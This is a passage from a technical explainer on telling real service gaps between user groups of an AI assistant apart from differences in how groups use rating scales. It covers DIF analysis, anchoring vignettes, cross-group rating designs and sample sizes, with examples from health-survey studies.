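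| Question | True shift | Apparent shift, all others as anchors | After dropping question 5 from the anchors | After also dropping question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

At first the sound questions seem harder for B, and the other two look less unusual than they are. Analysts correct this gradually by dropping the worst question from the anchors and repeating the analysis, a procedure called purification. ETS does one round, removing suspicious questions from the matching score before calculating the final statistics.

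Purification goes wrong when most of the questions have DIF in the same direction. Suppose the true shifts are 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. In the first round, the two sound questions appear to shift by −0.6 and the other three by 0.4. The analyst drops the sound questions, finds that the remaining three agree perfectly, and stops. The anchors are now the three questions with DIF, so B's average experience looks 0.8 better than it is.

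Simulations support purification as a default, with reservations. *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* (Zwick, Ye and Isham, 2013) tested 40 combinations of sample size, ability and DIF. Purification generally gave better results when all the DIF ran in one direction and slightly worse results when positive and negative DIF balanced. The paper recommends purification when the pattern is unknown, because skipping it can do much more harm than using it. *Anchor Point Selection* likewise reports that using all other questions as anchors leads to many more false alarms when DIF doesn't balance.

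Another option is to use as anchors only the few questions that show the least sign of DIF. In the simulations of *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items*, anchor sets made of the best-ranked 20% of questions contained the least DIF, while an iterative procedure produced the most contaminated anchors in most conditions. But a short anchor gives a less precise comparison, and 20% of a four-question satisfaction survey is less than one question. A company with such a short survey has to choose its anchors by judgement, for example by including a question so factual that taste and translation can hardly affect it.

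### Effects that cancel in the total

Small DIF effects in single questions can add up and distort a survey's total score if they run in the same direction, while effects in opposite directions offset one another. If B's members are three percentage points less likely than matched members of A to say yes to each of ten questions, their totals will be 0.3 lower on average, though an analysis might not flag any of the ten.

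In *No impact of Asian ethnicity on EORTC QLQ-C30 scores*, Schwartz, Stark and colleagues (2021) compared how 171 Asian and 270 non-Asian patients with a rare blood disease answered a quality-of-life questionnaire designed for cancer patients. They matched patients on their total for each scale and applied logistic regression to 24 questions. Nine showed uniform DIF. Asian patients agreed more readily with some of these questions and non-Asian patients with others, and the researchers concluded that the effects cancelled within each scale. They also called every effect negligible, because group membership explained at most 1.8% of the variation in answers to a question, below their criterion of 13%.

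Both conclusions need some caution because the total for each scale included the question under test. If two patients have the same total and one scores higher on one question, that patient must score lower on another. The two questions about overall health and overall quality of life form their own scale, and their odds ratios, 0.51 and 1.90, are nearly reciprocals. They amount to one finding, that the two questions work differently relative to each other. Wallin and Huang show that such a pair can establish only this relative difference. Either question or both could be faulty. If Asian patients had answered both questions more harshly by the same amount, matching on the total would have hidden it.

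Whether an effect is "negligible" also depends on the standard used. On the delta scale, the odds ratio of 1.90 is about 1.5 and the study's most extreme, 0.49, is about 1.7. ETS would consider both large if the sample were big enough to confirm them. The conversion is rough because these questions had more than two possible answers, but it shows why Wallin and Huang warn against applying one method's cut-offs to another. Effects of this size can matter for single questions even if the total score is sound.

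### When the flagged question shows the service gap

A common response to a flagged question is to delete it. In the example with 400 users, A and B have the same number of people in each stratum, so their answers to the other questions are about equally positive. The only gap is on "the assistant understood my question", where 60% of A and 46% of B say yes. If the company deletes this question, the two groups will look equally satisfied in the survey.

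That would be right if the translation of "understood" sets a higher standard in B's language, but a serious mistake if the assistant misunderstands B more often, for instance because B's members write in a dialect it handles badly. The analysis can't distinguish these cases. It matches users on their overall experience, so a failure in only one part of the service also appears as DIF in the question about that part.

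Zieky likewise writes that DIF in tests is "NOT synonymous with bias". A mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry matches students mainly on algebra, so a fair geometry question may show DIF. In a licensing test for nurses, women may find a question about breast cancer easier than matched men do. The question is still fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, though it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. A question is unfair only if the DIF comes from something it isn't meant to measure. A satisfaction survey is meant to measure whether the assistant understands people, so if a question shows DIF because the assistant understands one group less well, that is no reason to drop it.

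Maeda and Lu found signs of the same thing in 42,180 questions from American school tests in English and mathematics. For each of eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys, they trained language models to predict a question's DIF from its wording. The models explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF. They then calculated which words contributed most to the predictions. Some looked like noise ("a", "two"), and names such as "John" and "Karen" tended to favour white students. But many were ordinary terms of the subject, such as "summarize" and "equation", which suggests that the DIF came from topics the tests covered by design.

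The word "summarize" predicted DIF in favour of girls and tended to appear in writing questions. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Boys would then do better on the rest of the test, but only the writing questions get flagged because there are fewer of them. This is their interpretation of the word lists, and a word can predict DIF without causing it. The same reasoning applies to satisfaction surveys, though. If the company asked ten questions about being understood and one about politeness, B's poor results on the ten would largely determine its measured overall experience. The analysis might then flag the politeness question as favouring B.

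A question can also be flagged for a language difference when the real cause is ethnicity. Kwan, Fenwick and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing language and ethnic equivalence for health-related quality of life item banks*, tested 55 statements about physical functioning in Singapore. "I am able to use a pair of chopsticks" was much easier for Chinese participants than for Malay and Indian participants with the same physical functioning. It also showed large DIF between the English and Chinese versions of the survey, probably because the Malay and Indian participants had answered in English rather than because "chopsticks" was mistranslated.

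Kwan and colleagues deleted the chopsticks statement and one about rolling over in bed. After that, "I am bedridden" was no longer flagged, but "I am able to carry 2 bags filled with groceries" was. They kept the groceries statement and one about running a marathon because both had DIF only slightly above the cut-off and no other statements covered the same abilities. Deleting the chopsticks statement was reasonable because the aim was to measure physical health. If the aim had been to find out who could eat comfortably in a canteen that provides only chopsticks, the flag would have indicated a real problem.

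To investigate the wording without deleting the question, the company could show a random half of B's members a new translation. If the gap shrinks in that half, the old wording was at least partly responsible. If it doesn't, the company should look for failures in the service. Meanwhile, it can leave the question out of the matching score and still report the answers. Purification only requires removing the question from the score, so a team that runs it automatically should check that its software hasn't also dropped the question from the results.

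Someone other than the product team should make the final decision on whether to delete a question. ETS sends category C questions to reviewers who didn't work on the test, including some from outside the organization, because its own developers might be too lenient toward questions they chose. A company instead has an incentive to delete the question, because doing so removes evidence against its product.

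### Why harsher ratings on every question look like worse service

DIF analysis can find a question that differs from the others. It can't find a habit that shifts every answer together, and the factor model from the invariance tests shows why. Suppose B's members mark harshly, so that their intercept τⱼ on each question j is lower by c times its loading λⱼ. With ξ as a person's experience and ε as the error, their answers are

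x = (τⱼ − cλⱼ) + λⱼξ + ε = τⱼ + λⱼ(ξ − c) + ε

The right-hand side describes people who use the scale the same way as A's members but whose experience is worse by c. The two descriptions give the same answer for every person and every question, and so the same means, spreads and correlations. A larger sample therefore can't help distinguish them.

With c = 1, the four-question satisfaction survey looks like this:

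| Question | Loading | A's intercept | B's intercept if service is worse | B's intercept if ratings are harsher | B's mean in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood me | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Correct | 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Useful | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Respectful | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

B's average experience is −1 if worse service explains the whole gap, and 0, the same as A's, if harsher rating does. Mixtures of the two fit equally well. B's experience could be −0.5, with half the shift in the intercepts, or +0.5, if B is better served than A and rates very harshly. So we can't tell from the survey which group has the better experience.

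Matching on other answers doesn't help either. A harsh rater in group B who had a good experience gives the same answers as an ordinary rater in group A who had a mediocre experience, so the analyst pairs them and finds that they agree on every question.

The same argument holds for yes-or-no questions, with log-odds in place of average answers. In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) add that this shift is the only thing the data can't determine in their model, if there are at least three questions and both groups are large. Their model assumes that each question has the same loading in both groups. If the loadings can differ, the data can't determine the unit of experience either. When every loading is larger in B by the same factor, the answers look just like those of a group whose experiences vary more. A company therefore can't learn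 from a survey whether to correct B's wider spread of ratings by dividing by the standard deviation.

Real harshness may not match the loadings so closely. Suppose A and B have equally good experiences, but B's members take half a point off every answer. This lowers "respectful" by more than its small loading would predict, so an analyst could notice a problem, but most of the shift would still look like worse service. A standard method that minimizes the total amount of DIF would estimate B's experience as 0.625 standard deviations below A's. It would also estimate that B's members rate "correct" 0.125 points and "respectful" 0.25 points too low. The company would see a substantial service gap and two slightly faulty questions, when in fact the service is equally good and harshness lowers all four answers by the same amount.

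### What methods without preset anchors assume

Many methods are designed to find DIF without a list of trusted anchors. Each relies instead on an assumption about the pattern of DIF across questions.

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| All other questions as anchors | Positive and negative DIF roughly cancel |
| Purification | Early rounds remove the faulty questions and keep the sound ones |
| Penalized estimation (such as the lasso) | Only a few questions have DIF |
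| Smallest total DIF | Among all explanations that fit equally well, the true one has the least DIF in total |
| Approximate invariance | Every question may have some DIF, but the amounts are small and centred on zero |

Penalized estimation fits all the questions at once and penalizes the size of each DIF effect, which pushes small estimates to exactly zero. Chen and colleagues assume that the total DIF is as small as possible. Their procedure first treats an arbitrary question as the anchor, then shifts B's average experience until the sizes of the DIF effects have the smallest possible sum. If all the loadings are equal, this is the same as subtracting the median effect from each one. If an analyst wrongly picks the fifth question as the anchor in Wallin and Huang's example, the estimated shifts are −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. Their median is −0.8, and subtracting it restores the true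 values of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8.

This is sure to work if more than half of the questions are free of DIF and all have the same loading. If the largest loading is twice the smallest, as in the four-question survey, the guarantee requires more than two thirds of the questions to be free of DIF, which means at least three of the four. Fewer can be enough when the questions with DIF are biased in different directions. Chen and colleagues' method classifies questions about as accurately as the lasso when DIF is large. Its main advantage is that it gives valid p-values and confidence intervals. Purification and the lasso generally don't, because they use the same data to choose the anchors and to test the questions.

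The assumption that most questions are sound is reasonable for school tests, because experts write and review the questions and the faults that remain tend to be local, such as an unfamiliar word. Only about 6% of the questions in Maeda and Lu's data had at least intermediate DIF between girls and boys. The assumption is much weaker when the suspected cause is how people use the rating scale, because a person who marks harshly is likely to do so on every question. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) acknowledges that the distinction between DIF and a real difference between the groups becomes weak once DIF is pervasive.

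If B's ratings are harsher in proportion to each question's loading, every method in the table attributes the whole shift to worse service and gives no warning, because an explanation with no DIF satisfies every method's assumptions. A set of preset anchors would fail in the same way if B's members also rated those questions harshly.

An analyst can instead assume, for example, that harshness lowers the score on every question by the same number of points. The gap on each question is then a constant plus the loading times B's shortfall in experience, and if the loadings differ, the analyst can estimate both the constant and the shortfall. In the table of four questions above, the gaps are exactly proportional to the loadings, so this assumption also attributes the whole difference to service. But the answers give no evidence that harshness works this way.

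When plausible assumptions lead to different results, Wallin and Huang recommend reporting the results under several of them. Agreement between the results is reassuring about faults in one or two questions, but it can't rule out a habit that affects every question. That requires information from outside the survey, such as both groups' scores for the same set of answers, or outcomes that don't depend on anyone's rating.

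## Having both groups rate the same answers

When members of A and B rate the same answers, a difference in the answers can't explain a difference in the ratings. In a satisfaction survey, a group that rates everything harshly can look exactly like a group that gets worse service. The harsh group also gives the shared answers lower ratings, which is information the survey lacks.

### Anchoring vignettes

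Survey researchers do this with short stories called anchoring vignettes. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then had the same people use that scale to rate five invented characters who all lacked clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say, supports a candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is about to win. Moses, who has the least, can't vote and suffers in silence. Moses has the same amount of say whoever is rating him, so if one person gives him a 1 and another a 2, they are using the scale differently.

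The simplest adjustment replaces each person's rating of their own say with its position among that person's ratings of the characters. Someone who rates their own say below Moses's gets a 1, someone who rates it equal to his gets a 2, and so on up to 11 for someone who rates it above Alison's. King and colleagues tried this on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. In the raw ratings, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. The adjustment reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below Moses's.

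With two vignettes and a continuous scale, the adjusted rating is

(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

where y is a person's rating of their own situation and z₁ and z₂ are that person's ratings of the lower and the higher vignette. Applied to groups A and B, whose mean rewards are 0.80 and 0.30, the formula separates two explanations that standardized rewards can't. Suppose both groups also rate a weaker and a better shared answer.

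| | A | B, if its members mark harshly | B, if its answers are worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker shared answer | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Better shared answer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Mean for the group's own answers | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Adjusted mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

If B's members mark harshly, they rate the answers they receive halfway between the two shared ones, just as A's members do. If they receive worse answers, they rate them far below the weaker shared answer.

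Per-group standardization uses a similar formula, but it takes the mean and standard deviation from the answers each group happened to receive, so it removes the effect of bad service along with that of harsh marking. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, make the same objection to standardizing each person's answers to a well-being survey.

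### What the method assumes

King and colleagues make two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the characters. People who feel inferior to the characters might violate it by setting a higher bar for themselves than for the characters when judging who has "a lot of say". *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands each vignette's situation in the same way, apart from random error. It would fail if some respondents thought of influence through elections and others thought of influence through personal connections.

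For an assistant, response consistency could fail because people rate answers to a stranger's question more leniently than answers to a question they needed answered. If both groups are more lenient by the same amount, the effect cancels when the analyst compares them. But if only B's members are more lenient on the shared answers, the analyst will underestimate how harshly they normally rate, and the adjustment will leave some of that harshness in the estimated service gap.

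A failure of vignette equivalence could hide a service gap. If the shared answers are in standard English and B's members find standard English harder to follow, those answers serve B worse. B's members would therefore rate them lower, and the analyst would mistake part of the service gap for harsh marking.

Tests in health surveys give reason to doubt both assumptions. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* checked them against objective measures of mobility and cognition among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Both failed in comparisons between countries, though vignette equivalence held within some countries. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* adds that the two assumptions partly conflict. A detailed description leaves less room for different readings, but it also makes the character less like the respondents,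 who may then judge the character by a different standard than they use for themselves.

Vignettes can still improve a comparison. Menold, Biddle and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, surveyed refugees in Germany about health care, 183 in English and 121 in Arabic. Respondents rated their own last visit on seven points, such as waiting time and cleanliness, and also rated vignettes describing care that ranged from very good to very bad. The raw ratings failed every level of measurement invariance. After using the vignettes to rescale the ratings, the researchers could no longer reject configural or metric invariance, or scalar invariance when they treated the answers as ordered categories. With so few respondents, this is weak evidence that the rescaled ratings were fully comparable, but the same sample was large enough to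 reject invariance for the raw ratings.

Having both groups rate the same assistant answers reduces one weakness of vignettes. Benjamin and colleagues report a concern, raised by the economist Angus Deaton and others, that people fill in a story's missing details from their own lives. A rater who reads an actual answer has less to fill in but still has to imagine having asked the question.

### Three studies of patients' ratings

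In *Using Standardized Encounters to Understand Reported Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Patient Experiences* (2011), American health researchers Weinick, Elliott and colleagues investigated why some ethnic groups report worse care than others. They showed 567 white, African American and Latino adults several written vignettes and a video of a doctor with a patient. The groups had similar expectations of doctors and gave similar average ratings to the same encounters. The researchers concluded that differences in how these groups answer specific questions about their care may come mainly from the care itself. They didn't extend this conclusion to more subjective overall ratings, and they called the evidence preliminary.

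With this sample, "similar" ratings don't rule out a small difference in how the groups use the scale. If the three groups were equally large and the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100, the margin of error for a difference between two groups on one vignette would be about 5 points, so a difference of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

*Less Use of Extreme Response Options by Asians to Standardized Care Scenarios* (Mayer, Elliott and colleagues, 2016) compared ratings from 575 Asian and 505 white Americans. Each person read five vignettes in which a patient told a doctor about recurring headaches. Only the doctor's responsiveness varied. Everyone's ratings rose as it improved, but Asian respondents' ratings rose 15% less.

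*Use of Patient Experience Scales Differs by Education and Asian Race/Ethnicity* (Martino, Haas and Hays, 2023) reanalyzed the same data and reported the difference for each vignette. The table gives its results for how carefully the doctor listened. Respondents chose one of four options from "not at all" to "to a great extent", and the researchers converted these to a scale from 0 to 100. The predicted ratings are for respondents with the model's baseline values for age, sex and education.

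| Doctor in the vignette | White, predicted | Asian, predicted | Asian minus white | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least responsive) | 21.3 | 26.5 | +5.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | +2.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 60.6 | 57.8 | −2.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 72.4 | −3.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 (most responsive) | 86.6 | 81.9 | −4.7 | 1.4 |

The Asian respondents used a narrower range of the scale rather than being harsher in general. They rated the worst doctor more generously and the best doctor less generously. The groups' average ratings over the five vignettes differ by only 0.6 points, so from the averages alone, the groups would seem to use the scale almost identically.

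These findings don't contradict those of Weinick and colleagues, whose sample had no Asian group. Scale use can differ between some groups but not others, so a team has to measure it for the groups it wants to compare.

### Adjusting an observed gap

Suppose a clinic's white patients give its doctors an average of 86 for listening carefully and its Asian patients give them 79. Mayer and colleagues note that real ratings mostly lie near the top of the scale, so the most responsive doctor is the relevant comparison. Asian respondents rated that doctor 4.7 points lower than white respondents did for the same behaviour. Subtracting this from the 7-point gap leaves 2.3 points that may reflect worse care.

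A more careful adjustment is to convert the Asian rating of 79 to the white scale. On the Asian scale, 79 lies 69% of the way from the fourth doctor (72.4) to the fifth (81.9). The same position between those doctors on the white scale is 83.2, so the remaining gap is 2.8 points. This adjustment is slightly smaller because the groups differ less on the fourth doctor than on the fifth.

Both results are uncertain. With a standard error of 1.4, the difference of 4.7 could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 to 7.4. Even if the clinic's own averages were exact, the gap left after simple subtraction could be anywhere from 5.0 points to slightly below zero.

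The correction reverses at the bottom of the scale. If both groups gave a clinic an average of about 25, the Asian patients would probably be getting worse care than the white patients, because Asian patients rate very poor care more generously. Benjamin and colleagues also found that the size of the adjustment depends on the level of the ratings. They asked about 3,350 people to rate things such as the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100. Many demographic groups gave similar ratings on questions with an average near 70, but many of the same groups diverged on questions with an average near 55. A team should therefore include some shared answers with ratings close to those it wants to adjust.

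A single correction for a whole user group can also be wrong for parts of it. Among people who hadn't attended college, Asian respondents rated the best doctor 10.1 points lower than white respondents did, compared with 5.0 points among people with at least some college. At a clinic whose patients mostly hadn't attended college, correcting by 10.1 points would turn the 7-point gap into a 3-point advantage for Asian patients. But only 7% of the Asian respondents, about 40 people, hadn't attended college, and the 10.1-point estimate has a standard error of 4.7.

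Borrowing a correction from another survey is also risky. In the national patient survey that Ahmedov and colleagues analyzed, a correction of 4.7 points would more than remove the gap for office staff and leave a third of the gap for access to care. But Asian and white patients' ratings of doctors' communication, the subject of the vignettes, didn't differ significantly. Either Asian patients received better communication than white patients, or they compress their ratings less with the answer options used in most of that survey's communication questions. A company should measure scale use with the rating screen its users normally see.

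### Choosing answers that taste can't reorder

All of this assumes that groups rate a shared vignette differently because they use the scale differently. With an assistant's answers, the difference could equally come from taste. If A's members like brief answers and B's like detailed ones, A might rate a brief answer 0.80 and B might rate it 0.50, even if both use the scale the same way. An analyst who attributed the 0.30 difference to harsher marking by B would then add 0.30 to B's ratings of the answers it received, which could hide a real service gap.

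Similarly, Asian respondents may have rated the unresponsive doctor more generously because they avoid the ends of a scale, or because they mind that behaviour less. The vignettes alone don't show which explanation is right, but scale use is more likely because the pattern was similar for the questions on respect and time, and earlier studies had also found that Asian Americans choose extreme options less often.

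The problem is worse when groups disagree about which answers are better. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) had people of different ethnicities, ages and genders rate the harmfulness of AI-generated images from 0 to 4. They then calculated how reliably a higher score from each demographic group went with a more harmful image. The result depended on whose ratings they used to establish which images were more harmful. When they used trained raters who followed written guidelines, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest reliability. When they used the other untrained raters, groups of Black raters did. They suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may miss harms that historically marginalized groups perceive. Having both groups rate a shared set of such images would measure this disagreement as well as differences in how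 they use the scale.

A shared set should therefore consist of answers that everyone would rank in the same order. The simplest example is a correct answer and the same answer with an error. If the question is how to split an $84 bill among six people, one version says $14 each and the other $16. Both have the same length, tone and language, so a taste for brevity or formality can't change which one people prefer. A set with several levels of quality might add a version that also gets the number of people wrong and one that doesn't address the question at all.

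The errors have to be easy to notice. If A's members check the sum and B's members don't, B will rate the two versions alike, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that B uses a narrow range of the scale.

A pretest can show whether people agree on the order. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, tested pictures of people with different levels of pain and other health problems on 201 Americans. They kept the pictures that most people ranked in the intended order, and about 80% to 97% of people ranked the chosen sets correctly. A company could run the same test separately in A and B and drop any question on which either group often reverses the order.

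Two groups can rank answers in the same order and still differ in how far apart they rate them. Suppose the error lowers the rating by 0.40 in A and by 0.60 in B. B's members may use more of the scale, or they may care more about accuracy. To help tell which, the company can add items in which nobody has a stake, such as the circles that Benjamin and colleagues used. If B's ratings of circles are also more spread out, a general habit is the likelier explanation. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that general habits account for roughly three fifths of the variation in scale use. The rest depends on the kind of thing people are rating, so the company still needs both groups to rate the same answers.

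The raters can also be language models. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed models that judge hate speech on a scale built from human ratings. It fixed each comment's score at the value estimated from those ratings to estimate how the models rated the same comments. Any bias in the human ratings carries over into the scale, just as any bias among A's members would carry over into a shared set that only they had graded.

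### When each group rates the other's answers

A graded set shows how the two groups use the scale, but it contains none of the answers the assistant normally gives them. A two-by-two design uses those answers. The company picks questions that both groups ask and has the assistant answer each one twice, once for a member of A and once for a member of B. Raters from both groups then score both sets of answers without knowing whom each answer was for. Suppose the averages are as follows.

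| | Answers produced for A | Answers produced for B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Rated by B | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Each group's rating of its own answers gives the familiar gap of 0.50. The other two cells make it possible to divide this gap, if three things add up to a rating:

- **Scale use:** A's members rate every answer higher than B's members do by an amount S.
- **Quality:** The answers produced for A are better than those produced for B by an amount Q, whoever rates them.
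- **Matching benefit:** An answer earns an extra amount M from the group it was produced for, because it fits that group's tastes.

The gap between the groups' ratings of their own answers is S + Q, since both ratings include M. When each group rates the other's answers, A's average exceeds B's by S − Q, because A is now rating the poorer set. This gives

S + Q = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50
S − Q = 0.50 − 0.50 = 0

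so S and Q are both 0.25. Half of the gap comes from scale use and half from quality. The two ratings of matched answers add up to 1.10 and the two ratings of unmatched answers to 1.00. The difference of 0.10 is twice the matching benefit, so M is 0.05.

This calculation assumes that the matching benefit is the same in both groups, which is doubtful in the situation the company is worried about. If the assistant learned mostly from A's feedback, it may fit answers to A's tastes well and to B's hardly at all. It might even give B's members answers based on a stereotype, which they like less than answers produced for someone else. If each group has its own matching benefit, four averages are too few to determine all the unknowns. Every row below reproduces all four cells of the table.

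| Matching benefit, A | Matching benefit, B | Scale use | Quality | Total service gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The total service gap is the difference in quality plus A's matching benefit minus B's. It includes the matching benefits because an answer that ignores what B's members want serves them worse, even if it would suit someone else. If the assistant has learned B's tastes poorly, assuming equal benefits makes B's members look like harsher raters than they are and the service gap look smaller than it is.

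An experiment with real patients shows how wrong the assumption can be. In *Impact of Physician Race on Patient Decision-Making and Ratings of Physicians*, Saha and Beach (2020) showed 107 Black and 131 white patients a video of a doctor recommending heart surgery. Black and white actors played the doctor using the same scripts, and each patient saw a randomly chosen video. Patients gave the doctor an overall rating from 0 to 4.

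| | Black doctor | White doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by Black patients | 3.22 | 2.34 |
| Rated by white patients | 2.50 | 2.42 |

Almost all of the matching benefit came from Black patients, who rated a Black doctor 0.88 points higher than a white one. White patients rated the Black doctor only 0.08 points higher. An analyst who assumed that the benefit was equal in both groups would average these differences and conclude that the Black doctors had performed 0.48 points better, although everyone had followed the same scripts. The analyst would also conclude that Black patients rate all doctors 0.32 points more generously. If the doctors' performance is treated as equal, Black patients are instead estimated to rate 0.16 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance.

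Saha and Beach attribute the effect to trust. Half of the Black patients reported past racial discrimination in health care, compared with 12% of the white patients. The difference between Black patients' ratings of Black and white doctors was 1.56 points when the doctor had a brisk, technical style and 0.57 when the doctor was warm and involved the patient. The experiment also suggests that vignette equivalence can fail, since patients can experience the same words differently depending on who says them. Giving an assistant a name, a voice or an accent could have a similar effect, so the shared answers should appear without any of these unless the company wants to study them.

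### Combining the two designs

Adding a graded set removes the need to assume equal matching benefits. Its answers were not produced for either group, and everyone agrees on their order, so a difference in ratings measures how differently the groups use the scale. Suppose A gives the correct answers an average of 0.90 and the flawed ones 0.50, while B gives them 0.70 and 0.30. B's ratings are 0.20 lower at both levels, so S is 0.20. In the table of possible explanations, only the row with a matching benefit of 0.10 for A and none for B has this value. The service gap is therefore 0.30, of which 0.20 comes from poorer answers in general and 0.10 from the assistant's failure to fit its answers to B.

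The company needs only the graded set and each group's ratings of its own answers to find the total gap of 0.30. The cross-ratings show what kind of fix would help. If the gap were all quality, the answers that A gets would serve B's members well. If it were all matching, those answers would be no better for B's members than their own, and the assistant would have to learn what they want.

If the spread of B's ratings of the graded set also differed from A's, the company could convert B's ratings as in the clinic example, by finding where B's own answers fall between the graded ones. This assumes that the two groups' scales are related by a straight line. Benjamin and colleagues found that a straight line fitted well once they allowed for random error. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found only mild departures from evenly spaced scale use in its own experiments, then examined how such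 departures would affect more than 40,000 published estimates about well-being. The direction of an effect rarely changed, but comparisons of effect sizes became unreliable. By analogy, a company can be fairly confident in a finding that B is worse served, but less confident that the service gap is exactly 60% of the raw gap.

### How many raters and how many answers

The required number of raters depends on how much ratings vary and how small a difference matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

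n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / d)²

raters. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a difference of 0.05, n is 392, or about 400 raters per group. A standard deviation of 0.25 is realistic on a scale from 0 to 1, since the overall ratings that Saha and Beach collected had standard deviations between 24% and 31% of the scale. At 31%, each group would need about 600 raters. Halving the difference to be detected would quadruple the number.

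The two-by-two design needs no more raters. If half of the 400 raters in each group score an answer produced for A and the other half score one produced for B, the company has the same 80% chance of detecting a scale-use difference, a quality difference or an equal matching benefit of 0.05.

Estimating the service gap takes more data because the errors of two measurements combine. If 400 people per group rate their own answers and another 400 per group rate the graded set, each difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.018. The adjusted gap then has a standard error of 0.025, so an estimate of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.35. If the same people rate both, the estimate should be more precise, because harsh raters will be harsh both times and much of that variation will cancel.

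Not every user has to rate the shared answers. King and colleagues developed a statistical model that needs vignette ratings from only a random part of the sample. This helps because long sets of vignettes are a burden. In the refugee survey, five vignettes for each of the seven questions would have meant 35 extra ratings per person. The company can use this kind of subsample to correct group averages, but it shouldn't correct each user's score separately. Benjamin and colleagues show that individual corrections are biased and noisy when each person has answered only a few calibration questions.

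More raters can't make up for too few answers. If the graded set consists of one question about a restaurant bill and B's members rarely split bills, 10,000 raters will give the company a precise estimate of B's reaction to that question but little information about how B rates anything else. The company should use several dozen questions on different subjects, give each rater a random handful, and check whether the difference between A and B is similar across questions. If it is about 0.20 on nearly all of them, scale use is a reasonable explanation. If it is 0.60 on a third of the questions and zero on the rest, the company should find out what those questions have in common before it corrects anyone's ratings.

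## Measuring service quality without relying on users' ratings

Having both groups rate the same answers shows how each group uses the rating scale, but it doesn't help when raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one. If an assistant gives a user the wrong drug dose in clear, confident prose, the user may rate the answer highly. To find such failures, a company needs measures that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether the answer was correct, whether the code ran, or how long the user waited.

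These outcomes can correct ratings that are too high or too low. Suppose groups A and B both rate the assistant 0.80 on average, but experts find that 90% of A's answers are correct and only 70% of B's. B's members are content with worse service. If B's average is instead 0.30 and 90% of the answers are correct in both groups, B's members may be rating harshly, but the assistant could still be failing them in a way that correctness doesn't capture, such as its tone.

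### How low expectations hide poor service

In a 2002 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the economist Amartya Sen compared how much illness people reported in different Indian states (quoted in Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, *Morbidity in India since 1944*, 2017). Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest life expectancy of any state, yet its people reported the most illness by a wide margin. People in Bihar, which had low life expectancy and poor schools and clinics, reported the least. Sen argued that education and access to doctors make people better at recognizing illness, while people without them may think a treatable condition is a normal part of life. He added that Americans reported even higher rates of the same illnesses than Keralans did.

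Life expectancy, which doesn't depend on how people describe their own health, suggests that Bihar needs doctors more than Kerala does. An official who relied on those descriptions alone would send doctors to Kerala.

Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people* covers a more recent national survey with a similar pattern and points to an explanation other than Sen's, Kerala's ageing population. In one study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues review, the odds of reporting an ailment were about four times as high for people over 60 as for younger adults. So some of the extra illness reported in Kerala is probably real.

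Comparisons between individuals also seem to contradict Sen's claim. *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) analyzed three national surveys and found that Indians with no education reported more illness than the most educated. It concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of self-reports. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar result in a 2014 survey.

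But people's reports of illness can correctly show which group is sicker and still greatly understate the gap. Suppose 60% of people without schooling are ill and half of those who are ill notice, while 25% of educated people are ill and 80% of those who are ill notice. Then 30% of the first group and 20% of the second report an illness, a gap of 10 percentage points when the true gap is 35.

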